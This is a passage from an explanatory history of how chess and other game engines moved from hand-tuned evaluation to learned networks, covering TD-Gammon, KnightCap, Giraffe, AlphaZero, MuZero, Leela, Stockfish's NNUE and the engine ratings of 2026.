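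Fishtest can also tune parameters without anyone proposing their values. It uses a method called SPSA, which shifts many parameters slightly in random directions, plays games between versions with opposite shifts, and moves the parameters towards the version that scores better. This adjusts the weights directly for winning games, rather than for matching expert moves or predicting results.

Experts thus lost authority over the weights well before they lost it over the features. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a thesis about the engine of that name, lists nine groups of terms in Stockfish's evaluation function, including pawn structure, king safety and space. Two years after Fishtest began testing the terms' values in games, all of them were still terms that people had named. Game results could also lead to the removal of a term that people believed in, but someone still had to think of its replacement.

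Buro explains the gap by noting that once the features are fixed, finding good weights is a well-understood mathematical problem, because a computer can calculate whether a small change to a weight reduces the error. Finding new features means searching a vastly larger set of possibilities with much less guidance. Still, Buro found it surprising that, despite Samuel's work, the developers of the best programs were choosing weights by hand until shortly before 2000.

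### TD-Gammon finds its own features

Some researchers had already tried to have programs learn the features as well as the weights. The most successful early attempt was TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the network started with random weights and, in the earliest experiments, received only the number of checkers each side had at each location on the board.

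The program learned by temporal-difference learning, which resembles Samuel's method. Suppose the network estimates White's chance of winning at 60 percent, then at 70 percent after the next move. The program adjusts the weights to move the earlier estimate towards the later one. It also corrects estimates from further back in the game, by smaller and smaller amounts. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate, so information about who won gradually spreads back to earlier positions.

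After 200,000 games of self-play, the version that saw only the raw board was about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features. Some groups of weights in the network resembled features that a programmer might have chosen. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, and the resulting program, also trained by self-play, was much stronger than both.

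The first full version of TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991. A later version lost by one point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie. TD-Gammon also changed how experts play. For decades they had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a checker to a point where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, which nearly all experts then adopted. Its remaining weaknesses were mostly technical errors in endgames, which Tesauro expected a deeper search to fix.

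Backgammon suits this kind of learning unusually well. The dice lead the program into varied positions even when it always plays the move it rates highest, and they help ensure that games between random players eventually end. A small change in a position also usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, whereas in chess moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss.

### Three attempts in chess

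Chess was much harder, as NeuroChess showed in the mid-1990s. Thrun's program, described in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*, combined temporal-difference learning with a second network trained on 120,000 expert games to predict how positions develop. People still designed the features, and Berliner, the critic of Botvinnik's program, supplied one set. In one trial, NeuroChess used the features of GNU Chess, a freely available engine, and won 316 of 2,400 games against it when both searched two plies. It won only 11 when GNU Chess searched four.

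NeuroChess played openings especially poorly and often moved its queen to the centre within the first few moves. Grandmasters mostly put a queen there when it is safe, so central queens were associated with winning in their games. From this, NeuroChess learned that the centre was a good place for a queen. More self-play corrected the mistake but made training far slower. The network also took about a hundred times as long to evaluate a position as an ordinary weighted sum, which left less time for search.

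In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver went back to a weighted sum. To adapt temporal-difference learning to programs that search, they corrected the evaluation of the position at the end of the best line the search had found, rather than that of the position on the board. They started with every weight except the piece values at zero and let the program play people and other engines on an internet server. In three days and 308 games, its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, about the level of a human master. The learned weights were perhaps 50 to 100 rating points better than a set chosen by hand.

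This success depended on good starting weights and good opponents. When every weight began at the value of a pawn, KnightCap gained only about 300 points in more than 1,000 games. A copy that learned from 600 games against itself scored 11 percent against the version trained online. Chess has no dice to vary the play, so KnightCap's games against itself were too alike, whereas other players kept leading it into positions that it misjudged. KnightCap eventually had 5,872 features and easily beat Crafty, a leading free engine, when Crafty was limited to KnightCap's search depth. However, it ran about ten times slower than Crafty and regularly lost to faster programs that searched deeper.

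In 2015, Giraffe came closest to learning the features as well. Lai gave its neural network 363 numbers describing, among other things, where the pieces stand, how far they can move and which squares they attack. None of these numbers encoded whether a pawn was weak or a king unsafe. The network started with only a rough estimate of material, then trained for 72 hours on a 20-core machine by playing short stretches of games against itself. For variety, Lai started each stretch from a position in a database of computer games, with one random move added.

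On a test of 1,500 positions about strategy, Giraffe's score rose from about 6,000 to 9,500 out of 15,000, comparable with the best engines. Lai had still used human knowledge indirectly, by choosing the 363 inputs partly for how well a network could learn Stockfish's evaluation from them. The test also favoured Giraffe by avoiding positions that require deep calculation. Giraffe searched much more slowly than its rivals, so Lai also tested it with up to ten times as long per test position to let it search as many positions as they did. In ordinary play, without the extra time, it reached about the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, while Stockfish was already far beyond any human player.

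## AlphaZero and learning from the rules alone

After writing Giraffe, Matthew Lai joined DeepMind and helped build AlphaZero, which did not use the 363 inputs he had chosen for Giraffe. AlphaZero also had no opening book, endgame tablebases or human games to learn from. It replaced alpha-beta and its many chess-specific shortcuts with a more general search that DeepMind had already applied to Go. Silver and colleagues gave the program the rules of chess and had it play 44 million training games against itself.

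### From a random network to a trained one

AlphaZero stores what it learns about chess in a policy and value network, a neural network with two outputs. The first output, p, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, v, is the expected result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The builders set the network's weights, θ, to random numbers, so p and v meant nothing at first. Training then repeats these steps:

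1. The program searches the game tree from the current position, using p and v as a guide.
2. It chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one.
3. It does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The result z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. It adjusts the weights so that, for positions from its games, v comes closer to z and p comes closer to the search's preferences.
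5. It plays more games with the new weights.

At the start of training, only the rules provide reliable information. When the search reaches a checkmate, it uses the true result instead of the network's estimate, v, so even a program with a random network can find a mate in one. The first games therefore teach the network mainly about positions close to the end. Once v is roughly right for those, the search can use it to judge slightly earlier positions.

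### Choosing which line to search

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds the tree one position at a time. In each round, called a simulation, the program follows moves from the current position through the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, then runs the network on that position once. It stores the resulting move probabilities, p, for later rounds. It also includes the position's estimated value, v, in the running average of every move on the path, reversing the sign at each ply because a good position for one side is bad for the other.

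At each position on the way down, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability that the network gave it, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and C sets how much the second part of the formula counts. With C = 1.5 and N = 35, two moves might compare like this:

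| Move | Q | P | n | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The program searches B next, although the network gave A six times the probability. Suppose the new position after B gets a poor value of −0.65. B's average drops to 0.10 and its total to 0.23, so the program searches A in the next simulation.

The search eventually tries even a move that the network rates as very unlikely. An untried move with a P of 0.015 scores only 0.13 when N is 35, but 0.45 when N is 400. The network can therefore delay the search of a good move, but it can't exclude the move permanently, as a program that discards moves can.

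In the published settings, which a programmer quoted in the forum thread *Alphazero news*, C starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of simulations. It reaches only about 1.29 after 800 simulations, the number used for each move during training.

When the search ends, AlphaZero chooses a move by visit count rather than by average value. A move can have a high average after a few lucky evaluations, as B might in the table, but it collects many visits only if its value holds up as the search goes deeper. In matches AlphaZero plays the most visited move. In training it picked the first 30 moves of each game at random, in proportion to their visits. The builders also mixed random noise into P at the current position, with a weight of 25 percent, so a move the network put at 0.01 could occasionally start at 0.1 or more. This randomness gave AlphaZero's training games the variety that KnightCap's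 games against itself had lacked.

### What the update minimises

After the games, the program changes the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If v was 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and raising v to 0.4 reduces it to 0.36. Minimising this error over many similar positions pulls v towards their average result, as in Texel tuning.

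In the second term, π is the list of move probabilities that the search produces. If the search in the table had stopped after its 35 tries, π would be 0.86 for A and 0.14 for B. The formula multiplies the logarithm of each move's p by its π, adds the products and reverses the sign. With the network's original p values of 0.6 and 0.1, this gives 0.77. The lowest possible value is 0.41, which the network reaches when its probabilities match π exactly. The network therefore learns to immediately suggest the moves that the search needed many tries to settle on.

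The third term adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies the sum by a small constant c. It discourages large weights, which tend to appear when a network fits chance details of particular games.

Samuel's program and TD-Gammon had learned only to evaluate positions. AlphaZero also learned which moves to examine, a choice programmers had made with rules such as trying captures first.

### Why the search is a better teacher than the network

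The method works only if the search's move probabilities, π, are usually better than the network's own, p. They are, because the search tests the network's suggestions against the positions they lead to. If an attractive move loses a piece two plies later, the value estimate v falls once the search gets that far, and the search visits other moves more. Training on π then improves the network's suggestions, which makes the next search stronger and gives the network a better target.

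DeepMind measured how much search improved the play of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 when it played the move its network gave the highest probability, without any search. Even after 40 days of training, the network had not learned everything the search could find.

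The values in π also depend on how the search combines evaluations. With minimax, one badly wrong evaluation can reach the root. Suppose 100 positions are all level, but the network gives one of them +0.9. Minimax may pass the 0.9 up the tree if White can choose that line, while averaging all 100 gives 0.009. Silver and colleagues suggested that averaging lets errors cancel out and therefore suits a neural network, whose errors can be large and irregular. They did not test this by giving the same network to an alpha-beta search, and Stockfish later combined alpha-beta with a network very successfully.

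### Nine hours of training

Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final account of AlphaZero, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science* in December 2018, a year after the preprint. They used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's own chips for running neural networks, to play the training games, and 16 second-generation TPUs to update the weights. Training took about nine hours and 700,000 updates, each using 4,096 positions. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours, in test games with one second per move. Repeated runs reached similar strength, so the result didn't depend on a lucky set of starting weights.

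Readers can underestimate how much computing those nine hours involved, because the 5,000 chips together did about 45,000 chip-hours of work, which would take one chip more than five years.

The trained program then played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, for a score of 57.45 percent, or a lead of about 52 Elo points. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish.

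In a separate match, AlphaZero still won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, about 18 minutes per game to Stockfish's three hours. With that time limit, it examined roughly one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. Pete (2018) reports in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero.

AlphaZero also beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book. The book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games with White, which it had rarely done before. However, some of those wins came about because Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero vary its opening moves at random to avoid repeating the same games against a fixed book.

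Choosing an opening book was awkward. *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (Chess for All Ages, 2019) quotes Lai's explanation that critics would have found a bad line in any book and accused DeepMind of choosing the book for that line. The team settled on a book generated by Stockfish's own analysis.

### The dispute over the match conditions

DeepMind ran these matches partly because the first one had drawn so many complaints. In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 100 games without a loss. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, collected reactions from grandmasters and from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who objected to four things:

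- Each engine had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into recognising critical moments and spending more time on them, and a fixed time made that work useless.
- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- It ran on far more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested.
- Its hash table, the memory where an engine keeps results for reuse, was much too small for that many threads.

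Romstad expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions. The second match changed most of the settings:

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 main match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's threads | 64 | 44 |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
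| Lead in Elo points | about 100 | about 52 |

Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* adds that Stockfish's 2018 settings were those of the 2016 TCEC final, including tablebases for endings with up to six pieces. Draws rose from 72 to 84 percent, as Romstad had predicted, and AlphaZero's lead fell by about half. DeepMind had also retrained AlphaZero between the matches, so the new conditions may not account for the whole change. The 2017 conditions probably did exaggerate AlphaZero's advantage, but Stockfish still lost under the 2018 ones.

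To answer the complaint about the old version, DeepMind played another match against Stockfish's development version of 13 January 2018. The result was almost the same as against Stockfish 8. But by the time the paper appeared in December, Stockfish 10 was already available.

Besides the normal starting position, Silver and colleagues used 12 openings common in human play and the 50 openings from the 2016 TCEC final. AlphaZero won from each of the human openings and won the TCEC set overall, although both engines lost more often from the TCEC openings because many of those positions favour one side. These results answered the suspicion that AlphaZero could play well only in positions it tended to reach in its own games.

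The hardware was harder to compare. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura told Doggers that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop. This mixes up training and playing. AlphaZero needed thousands of chips to learn, but it played on a single machine with four TPUs. Stockfish's 64 threads were also well beyond a laptop. In the DeepMind blog post *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) compared one of these TPUs to a Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy.

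But four such processors still do far more arithmetic than an ordinary computer, and Stockfish could not use them. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", and no choice of machines would have given the two programs equal resources. The games at one tenth of the time are the best available answer to this problem, because they allow for a large error in comparing the hardware.

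### Leela Chess Zero

Nobody outside DeepMind could repeat the matches, because the company published pseudocode but not the program or its trained network. Romstad had suggested in 2017 that volunteers might train such an engine by pooling their computers. Gary Linscott, whose Fishtest already pooled volunteers' computers for Stockfish, announced Leela Chess Zero in January 2018. The project grew out of Leela Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto. Volunteers' computers played the training games and sent them to a central server, which updated the network.

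Leela's progress took months instead of hours. By December 2018, as Pete noted, it was competing with Stockfish and the other top engines in Chess.com's computer championship. In May 2019 it beat Stockfish in the TCEC final by 53½ to 46½, with 14 wins, 7 losses and 79 draws. An outside organiser set the conditions, and this version of Stockfish was much newer than the one AlphaZero had beaten.

Leela's developers changed AlphaZero's method over time, so Leela's success doesn't confirm AlphaZero's exact lead over Stockfish 8. It does show that the method works without DeepMind's staff or chips. Leela may depend more on familiar openings than its results suggest. Chess for All Ages quotes a forum user who found that Leela lost at least 50 Elo points in fast games when Stockfish used a varied opening book.

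### Human games against self-play

AlphaZero's success in chess does not show whether human games would have helped or harmed it, because DeepMind did not report a version trained on them. DeepMind did make that comparison in Go. Silver and colleagues trained one copy of a network to imitate players on KGS, an online Go server, and another copy through self-play. They tested both on professional games and played them against each other using the same kind of search.

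| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Average squared error in predicting the winner of professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The imitating network was better at predicting professionals' moves. It was also stronger early on because it learned from good examples, while the self-play network started with random moves. Within 24 hours, the self-play network was beating it. The self-play network was also better at judging who was winning, as measured by squared error, even in games between people, although the paper's text says the reverse.

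Deep Thought's team had seen something similar when agreeing with grandmasters more often stopped making their program stronger. Training a network to imitate people does not teach it to prefer better moves that they don't play. The Go experiment leaves some room for doubt, though, because the human training games came from amateurs, and the imitating network was not trained further by self-play.

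Another program, AlphaGo Master, comes closer to testing that combination. It used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and type of network, but started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. It also kept rollouts, in which a simple program quickly plays a position to the end of the game to help evaluate it. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11.

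Hand-designed features had helped TD-Gammon. AlphaGo Zero beat Master without them, but the two programs differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the match which human contributions held Master back, or whether a better mixture of human knowledge and self-play would have been stronger. Human games are still useful for starting training quickly, particularly when there isn't enough computing power for millions of games of self-play.

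### MuZero learns a model of the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules for three things: finding the position that follows a move, listing the legal moves, and recognising the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, a program that replaced all three with learned predictions.

MuZero has three networks. The first converts the recent board positions into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers with no fixed meaning. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and produces p and v, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. To search the line e4, e5, Nf3, the program converts the real position once and then applies the second network three times, without constructing the board after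 each move.

During training, MuZero takes a position from a finished game and follows the next five moves actually played, updating only the hidden state. At each step it compares its predictions with how the search had weighted the moves at that point, how the game ended, and what reward came next. All three networks are adjusted together to reduce the errors. The hidden state only has to contain what the program needs to predict good moves and results, even if that isn't enough to redraw the board.

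Illegal moves never occur in MuZero's training games, so the network soon gives them almost no probability. The search can continue past checkmate because, in training, the value stays the same after a game ends. Handling draws required changing the input AlphaZero had used. AlphaZero received the last eight positions and a counter for moves without a capture or pawn move, while MuZero received the last 100 positions, exactly enough to cover fifty moves by each side.

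MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi with 800 simulations per move, and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go, its learned model also worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than those in training. The same method set a new record on 57 Atari video games without a simulator to search with. Longer searches helped less in Atari, with no further gains after about 100 simulations, probably because the learned model was less accurate.

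People still had to program chess for MuZero to play. That program supplied the legal moves in the current position, carried out the chosen move and returned the result. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves well enough to plan, but it learned from a working game in which people had already defined the rules and what counts as winning.

### What people still supplied

AlphaZero's builders published their own list of the knowledge they had given it. They counted the rules, the grid structure of the inputs and outputs, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on game length. They did not count the search method or the computing budget, because neither is knowledge about chess. A fuller inventory looks like this:

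| Supplied by people | Form in AlphaZero for chess |
|---|---|
| Rules | Legal moves, their effects, the end of the game and its result, available to the search as well as in the actual game |
| Board encoding | 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers: the pieces and repetitions in the last eight positions, the side to move, castling rights, the move count and the number of moves without progress |
| Move encoding | 73 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, for 4,672 combinations of a starting square and a type of move |
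| Network type | A deep convolutional network, originally suited to images and Go |
| Search method | Monte Carlo tree search, with the selection formula, its constants and 800 simulations per training move |
| Exploration noise | Random changes to P at the current position, scaled to the usual number of legal moves |
| Value of a draw | 0, halfway between a win and a loss, also given to training games that ran past 512 moves |
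| Computing budget | 5,000 TPUs for playing, 16 for learning, and 700,000 updates |

The builders also chose the schedule for shrinking the updates during training, and they had AlphaZero use a twentieth of its remaining time on each move.

Some of these choices hardly mattered. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grids for moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was nearly the same. The type of network mattered a great deal, at least in Go. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same self-play games, switching to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, gained more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one gained about 600 more. Part of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over earlier versions therefore came from better engineering by people, not from the removal of human games.

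Unlike Deep Blue's tables of rook positions, these choices carry over to other games. Each of the network's filters covers a three-by-three square of points, which suits Go because stones interact with their neighbours. It suits chess less well, since a queen can cross the board in one move but the network needs seven layers to connect opposite edges. The same design still worked for chess, shogi and Go, with separate training for each. Apart from the rules and encodings, Silver and colleagues adjusted only the exploration noise and the schedule of updates. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2 percent of its games against the champion program Elmo.

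People disagree about how much innate knowledge such a list amounts to. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) summarises the argument of the psychologist Gary Marcus, who regards AlphaZero as a hybrid of learning and built-in human knowledge because it could not have learned tree search by itself.

The value of a draw is the smallest item in the table, and self-play could not have supplied it. AlphaGo Zero maximised its chance of winning, which was enough because its games of Go had no draws. For chess, the builders had AlphaZero maximise its expected result instead, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. AlphaZero therefore chooses a certain draw over a line that wins 40 percent of the time and loses the other 60, which is worth −0.2. If the builders had set a draw at −0.5, the same program would have learned to choose the riskier line.

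## How Stockfish replaced its hand-written evaluation

Stockfish's developers kept improving their hand-written evaluation after AlphaZero's victories. According to Stockfish's blog, version 11 was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat Leela in the final that ended in July 2020, with 23 wins, 16 losses and 61 draws. Stockfish was still evaluating positions using terms that people had written. The next month its developers added a small neural network that made it about 90 Elo points stronger, and they kept the alpha-beta search.

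The network was an NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu invented the design in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and the shogi engine YaneuraOu was the first to use it. Programmers from the shogi community then adapted it for Stockfish.

### A network that reuses its own sums

Earlier chess networks, such as those in NeuroChess and Giraffe, had been too slow for alpha-beta search. Nasu's design saves time because each position in a search differs from the previous one by a single move, so most of the calculation can carry over. The original version works like this:

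1. The network receives two descriptions of the position, one for each king. Each input stands for a simple fact, such as "White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3", and is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Every input has a column of 256 weights. For each king, the engine adds up the columns of the inputs that are 1, which gives 256 sums.
3. After a move, the engine subtracts the columns of the facts that are no longer true and adds the columns of the new ones.
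4. The engine raises any negative sum to zero and lowers any sum above a fixed maximum to that maximum. Small later layers reduce the resulting 512 numbers to 32, then to another 32, and finally to one score.
5. The alpha-beta search uses this score just as it used the hand-written one.

With 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and ten kinds of piece besides kings, there are 40,960 possible combinations for each king. The Chessprogramming wiki lists 41,024 inputs because the chess version kept one extra input per king square from shogi, where players can return captured pieces to the board. No more than 30 of these inputs can be 1 at once, since a chess game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings.

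Step 3 is easiest to follow with three sums instead of 256. Suppose the sums are 12, −4 and 7, and White moves a knight from f3 to e5. If the column for the knight on f3 is (3, 1, −2) and the column for the knight on e5 is (5, −1, 0), the engine subtracts the first and adds the second. The new sums are 12 − 3 + 5 = 14, −4 − 1 − 1 = −6, and 7 + 2 + 0 = 9. With all 30 non-king pieces on the board, calculating 256 sums from scratch takes 7,680 additions, while this update takes 512 additions and subtractions. A capture requires subtracting one more column. A king move changes every input in that king's description, so the engine has to recalculate that half from scratch.

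The limits in step 4 let the value of a piece depend on the others. For example, a sum might rise above zero only when an enemy queen and knight are both near the king, so the network can score the two together as more dangerous than either alone. Without the limits, the network would amount to a fixed value for each piece on each square, given the positions of the kings. Deep Blue's builders had to specify combinations like the queen and knight themselves, while NNUE learns them in training.

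An ordinary processor can run this network quickly. The first layer has about 10.5 million weights, but each move involves only a few columns of them, and the later layers have only about 17,000 weights. All the weights are small whole numbers, many of which a modern processor can add in a single instruction. A graphics card would offer little advantage because it works best on large batches of positions, whereas in alpha-beta search the score of one position often determines which is examined next.

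### Two evaluations, then one

Stockfish's developers merged the network into the main program on 6 August 2020. They had tested it against the hand-written evaluation in two long matches:

| Test | Wins | Draws | Losses | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 games, 10 seconds each plus 0.1 per move, one thread | 24,193 | 27,264 | 8,543 | 93 |
| 40,000 games, 20 seconds each plus 0.2 per move, eight threads | 12,756 | 24,567 | 2,677 | 89 |

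At first, users had to switch the network on themselves. Stockfish 12, the first release to include it, used it by default. In matches against version 11, Stockfish 12 won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost, where a pair is the same opening played once with each colour. The hand-written evaluation was less accurate than the network but faster, so the engine still used it when one side was so far ahead in material that accuracy hardly mattered.

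The developers then improved the network and stopped working on the hand-written evaluation. For version 14, in 2021, they enlarged the first layer from 256 sums per side to 520, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. They also let the later layers specialise in different phases of the game. A new tool could train a good network on a graphics card in a couple of hours, so people could try many designs.

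In July 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation, which made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code. In a note reprinted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux*, they explained that they had kept it partly in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network or new ideas for the search, but after five releases it had done neither. They considered it probably the best evaluation of its kind, but it no longer added much to the engine's strength. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the engine's rating by about two Elo points. A change that weakens the engine normally fails on Fishtest, but the developers accepted this tiny loss to avoid maintaining so much code.

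Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first version without the hand-written evaluation. A second, smaller network took over the old code's last job, which was evaluating positions that were easy to judge. The developers removed this network from version 19 because the main network was better in some of the positions the smaller one had been handling.

### The loss of terms that people could read

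Some users were unhappy about the deletion. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a forum thread started by Soszynski (2023), a programmer named Andrea, who develops an engine based on Stockfish called ShashChess, called it a very bad idea. The old evaluation had about a dozen main parts that corresponded to ideas in strategy books, and a programmer could switch each one on or off. NNUE was a black box by comparison. Andrea wanted the old terms for two purposes:

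- A player could compare the two evaluations to find out where a move stopped making sense in human terms.
- Switching off particular terms could produce a weaker opponent with believable gaps in its knowledge. Stockfish's own handicap mode mostly adds random mistakes.

Another user agreed that engines with adjustable settings were more fun to play against. A third had compared two copies of Stockfish that differed only in whether they included the old evaluation. In one position, the copy without it found a drawing line in 3 seconds, while the other was still choosing a losing capture after 38 seconds. A few chosen positions are weak evidence, but the official tests had already shown that Stockfish would lose almost no strength without the old evaluation.

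The developers judged the old code by how much it helped Stockfish win, and a term that only helped people understand a position had no value by that measure. The old terms had also stopped explaining most of Stockfish's choices in 2020, when the network took over. A player could still use them to see how a good hand-written evaluation would judge the same position, which was the comparison Andrea wanted. Stockfish is free software, so Andrea could keep the old evaluation as an option in ShashChess.

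### Where the training scores come from

The judgment behind a hand-written rule can remain in an engine after a programmer deletes the rule. NNUE learns by adjusting its weights until its scores match those already attached to millions of training positions. For the first networks, the training scores came from moderate-depth Stockfish searches that used the hand-written evaluation. If that evaluation included a bonus for passed pawns, the bonus affected the training scores, and the network could learn to reward passed pawns even though none of its inputs identified them.

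The network could nevertheless become better than the hand-written evaluation it learned from, because its training labels were the results of searches that used that evaluation. A search corrects many errors in the evaluation's scores, as Samuel had recognised in checkers, so the labels were more accurate than the evaluation alone. The network learned to approximate a search's result without searching, and alpha-beta then used the network's scores to search further.

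For Stockfish 14, the developers mixed billions of positions evaluated by Stockfish with billions evaluated by Leela. Leela had learned from its own games, so its scores did not come from hand-written terms. The Stockfish scores may still have partly reflected the old evaluation. By version 18, Stockfish's training data included more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored them all with a strong Leela network.

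The labels are therefore now Leela's evaluations. Stockfish's network learns to imitate a much larger network that learned to evaluate positions from the results of its own games, whereas AlphaZero's network learned from its own results directly. Researchers call this imitation distillation. People still influence the labels by designing Leela's training and choosing which positions to score, but no longer by listing what is good or bad in chess.

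Some papers have described Stockfish's evaluation as it worked in earlier versions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues wrote in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that Stockfish 16's network had learned from an earlier version that used human heuristics. That description fits the first networks better than those trained after 2021. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) still described Stockfish 17 as relying on hand-written evaluation functions, well after the developers had removed them.

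### The strongest engines in late 2026

Stockfish 19 came out in September 2026 and was up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 in the developers' tests. CCRL, a volunteer group that rates engines, put Stockfish at about 3650 in November, in games with 15 minutes for every 40 moves. Leela's latest stable release was version 0.32.1, from November 2025.

The ratings at the top are close. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) gives these figures for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game:

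| Engine | Rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 4101 | ±8 |
| Stockfish 18 | 4093 | ±9 |
| Torch v4 | 4081 | ±8 |
| Leela 0.32.1 | 4080 | ±21 |

These ratings can't be compared with the 3650 for ordinary chess, because they come from a different pool of games. The order of the first two is uncertain, because Stockfish 18 was seven points ahead of Reckless on CCRL's list for Chess324, another form of shuffled chess. Stockfish 19 had not yet entered either list.

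Stockfish's lead has been clearer in championship matches. Between January and April 2026 it won Season 29 of the TCEC, its twelfth season title in a row, by beating Reckless 59–41 in the final. Reckless, written by Arseniy Surkov, also combines alpha-beta with NNUE. Leela had lost the previous six finals to Stockfish, scoring between 41½ and 48 out of 100, and did not qualify for this one. Leela scored 50 percent against Stockfish in the league stage, but a participant in the forum discussion *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) pointed out that the two engines played too few games there for the result to mean much.

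AlphaZero had replaced both the hand-written evaluation and alpha-beta search, and either change might have explained its success. Engines that kept alpha-beta and adopted only the learned evaluation now win the main championship. Leela is still close enough to them in strength that its search can't be much worse, and the two kinds of engine run on different hardware, so the results don't show which search is better in general.

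### What people still design

Stockfish still decides where to search mainly by using rules and formulas that programmers propose and test on Fishtest, whereas AlphaZero's network learned which moves deserved attention. Under one such rule, Stockfish searches moves late in its ordering to a smaller depth, then searches them again more deeply if they turn out better than expected. A rule like this can make the engine miss a good move, so it has to save enough time to justify the risk.

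A newer rule, Correction History, adjusts the network's scores during a search. If the network rates a position as level, but deeper search repeatedly shows that positions with the same pawn structure are half a pawn worse for White, the engine lowers its scores for similar positions elsewhere in the tree. According to the developers, this and other changes in version 18 made Stockfish considerably better at judging fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has a defence the opponent can't break.

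Programmers have also brought some chess concepts back as inputs to the network. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) records that a developer added inputs for threats between pieces in November 2025. A network can in principle work out threats from where the pieces stand, but a small one has little capacity to do so. Version 19 dropped some redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns. Shannon's formula also had terms for how pawns stand in relation to each other, but he had to set their values himself, such as minus half a point for a doubled pawn. Stockfish's developers only choose which information the network receives, and training determines what it is worth.

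Human games and opening knowledge still help test chess engines. With Stockfish 16.1, the developers introduced a set of test openings built from the database of Lichess, a free chess server. According to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), Jeroen Noomen chose the openings for the TCEC Season 27 superfinal, and 47 percent of the games were draws.

### Playing without search

An engine would not need search rules if its network could judge positions well enough. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how far this idea could go by training a network to imitate Stockfish. They took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

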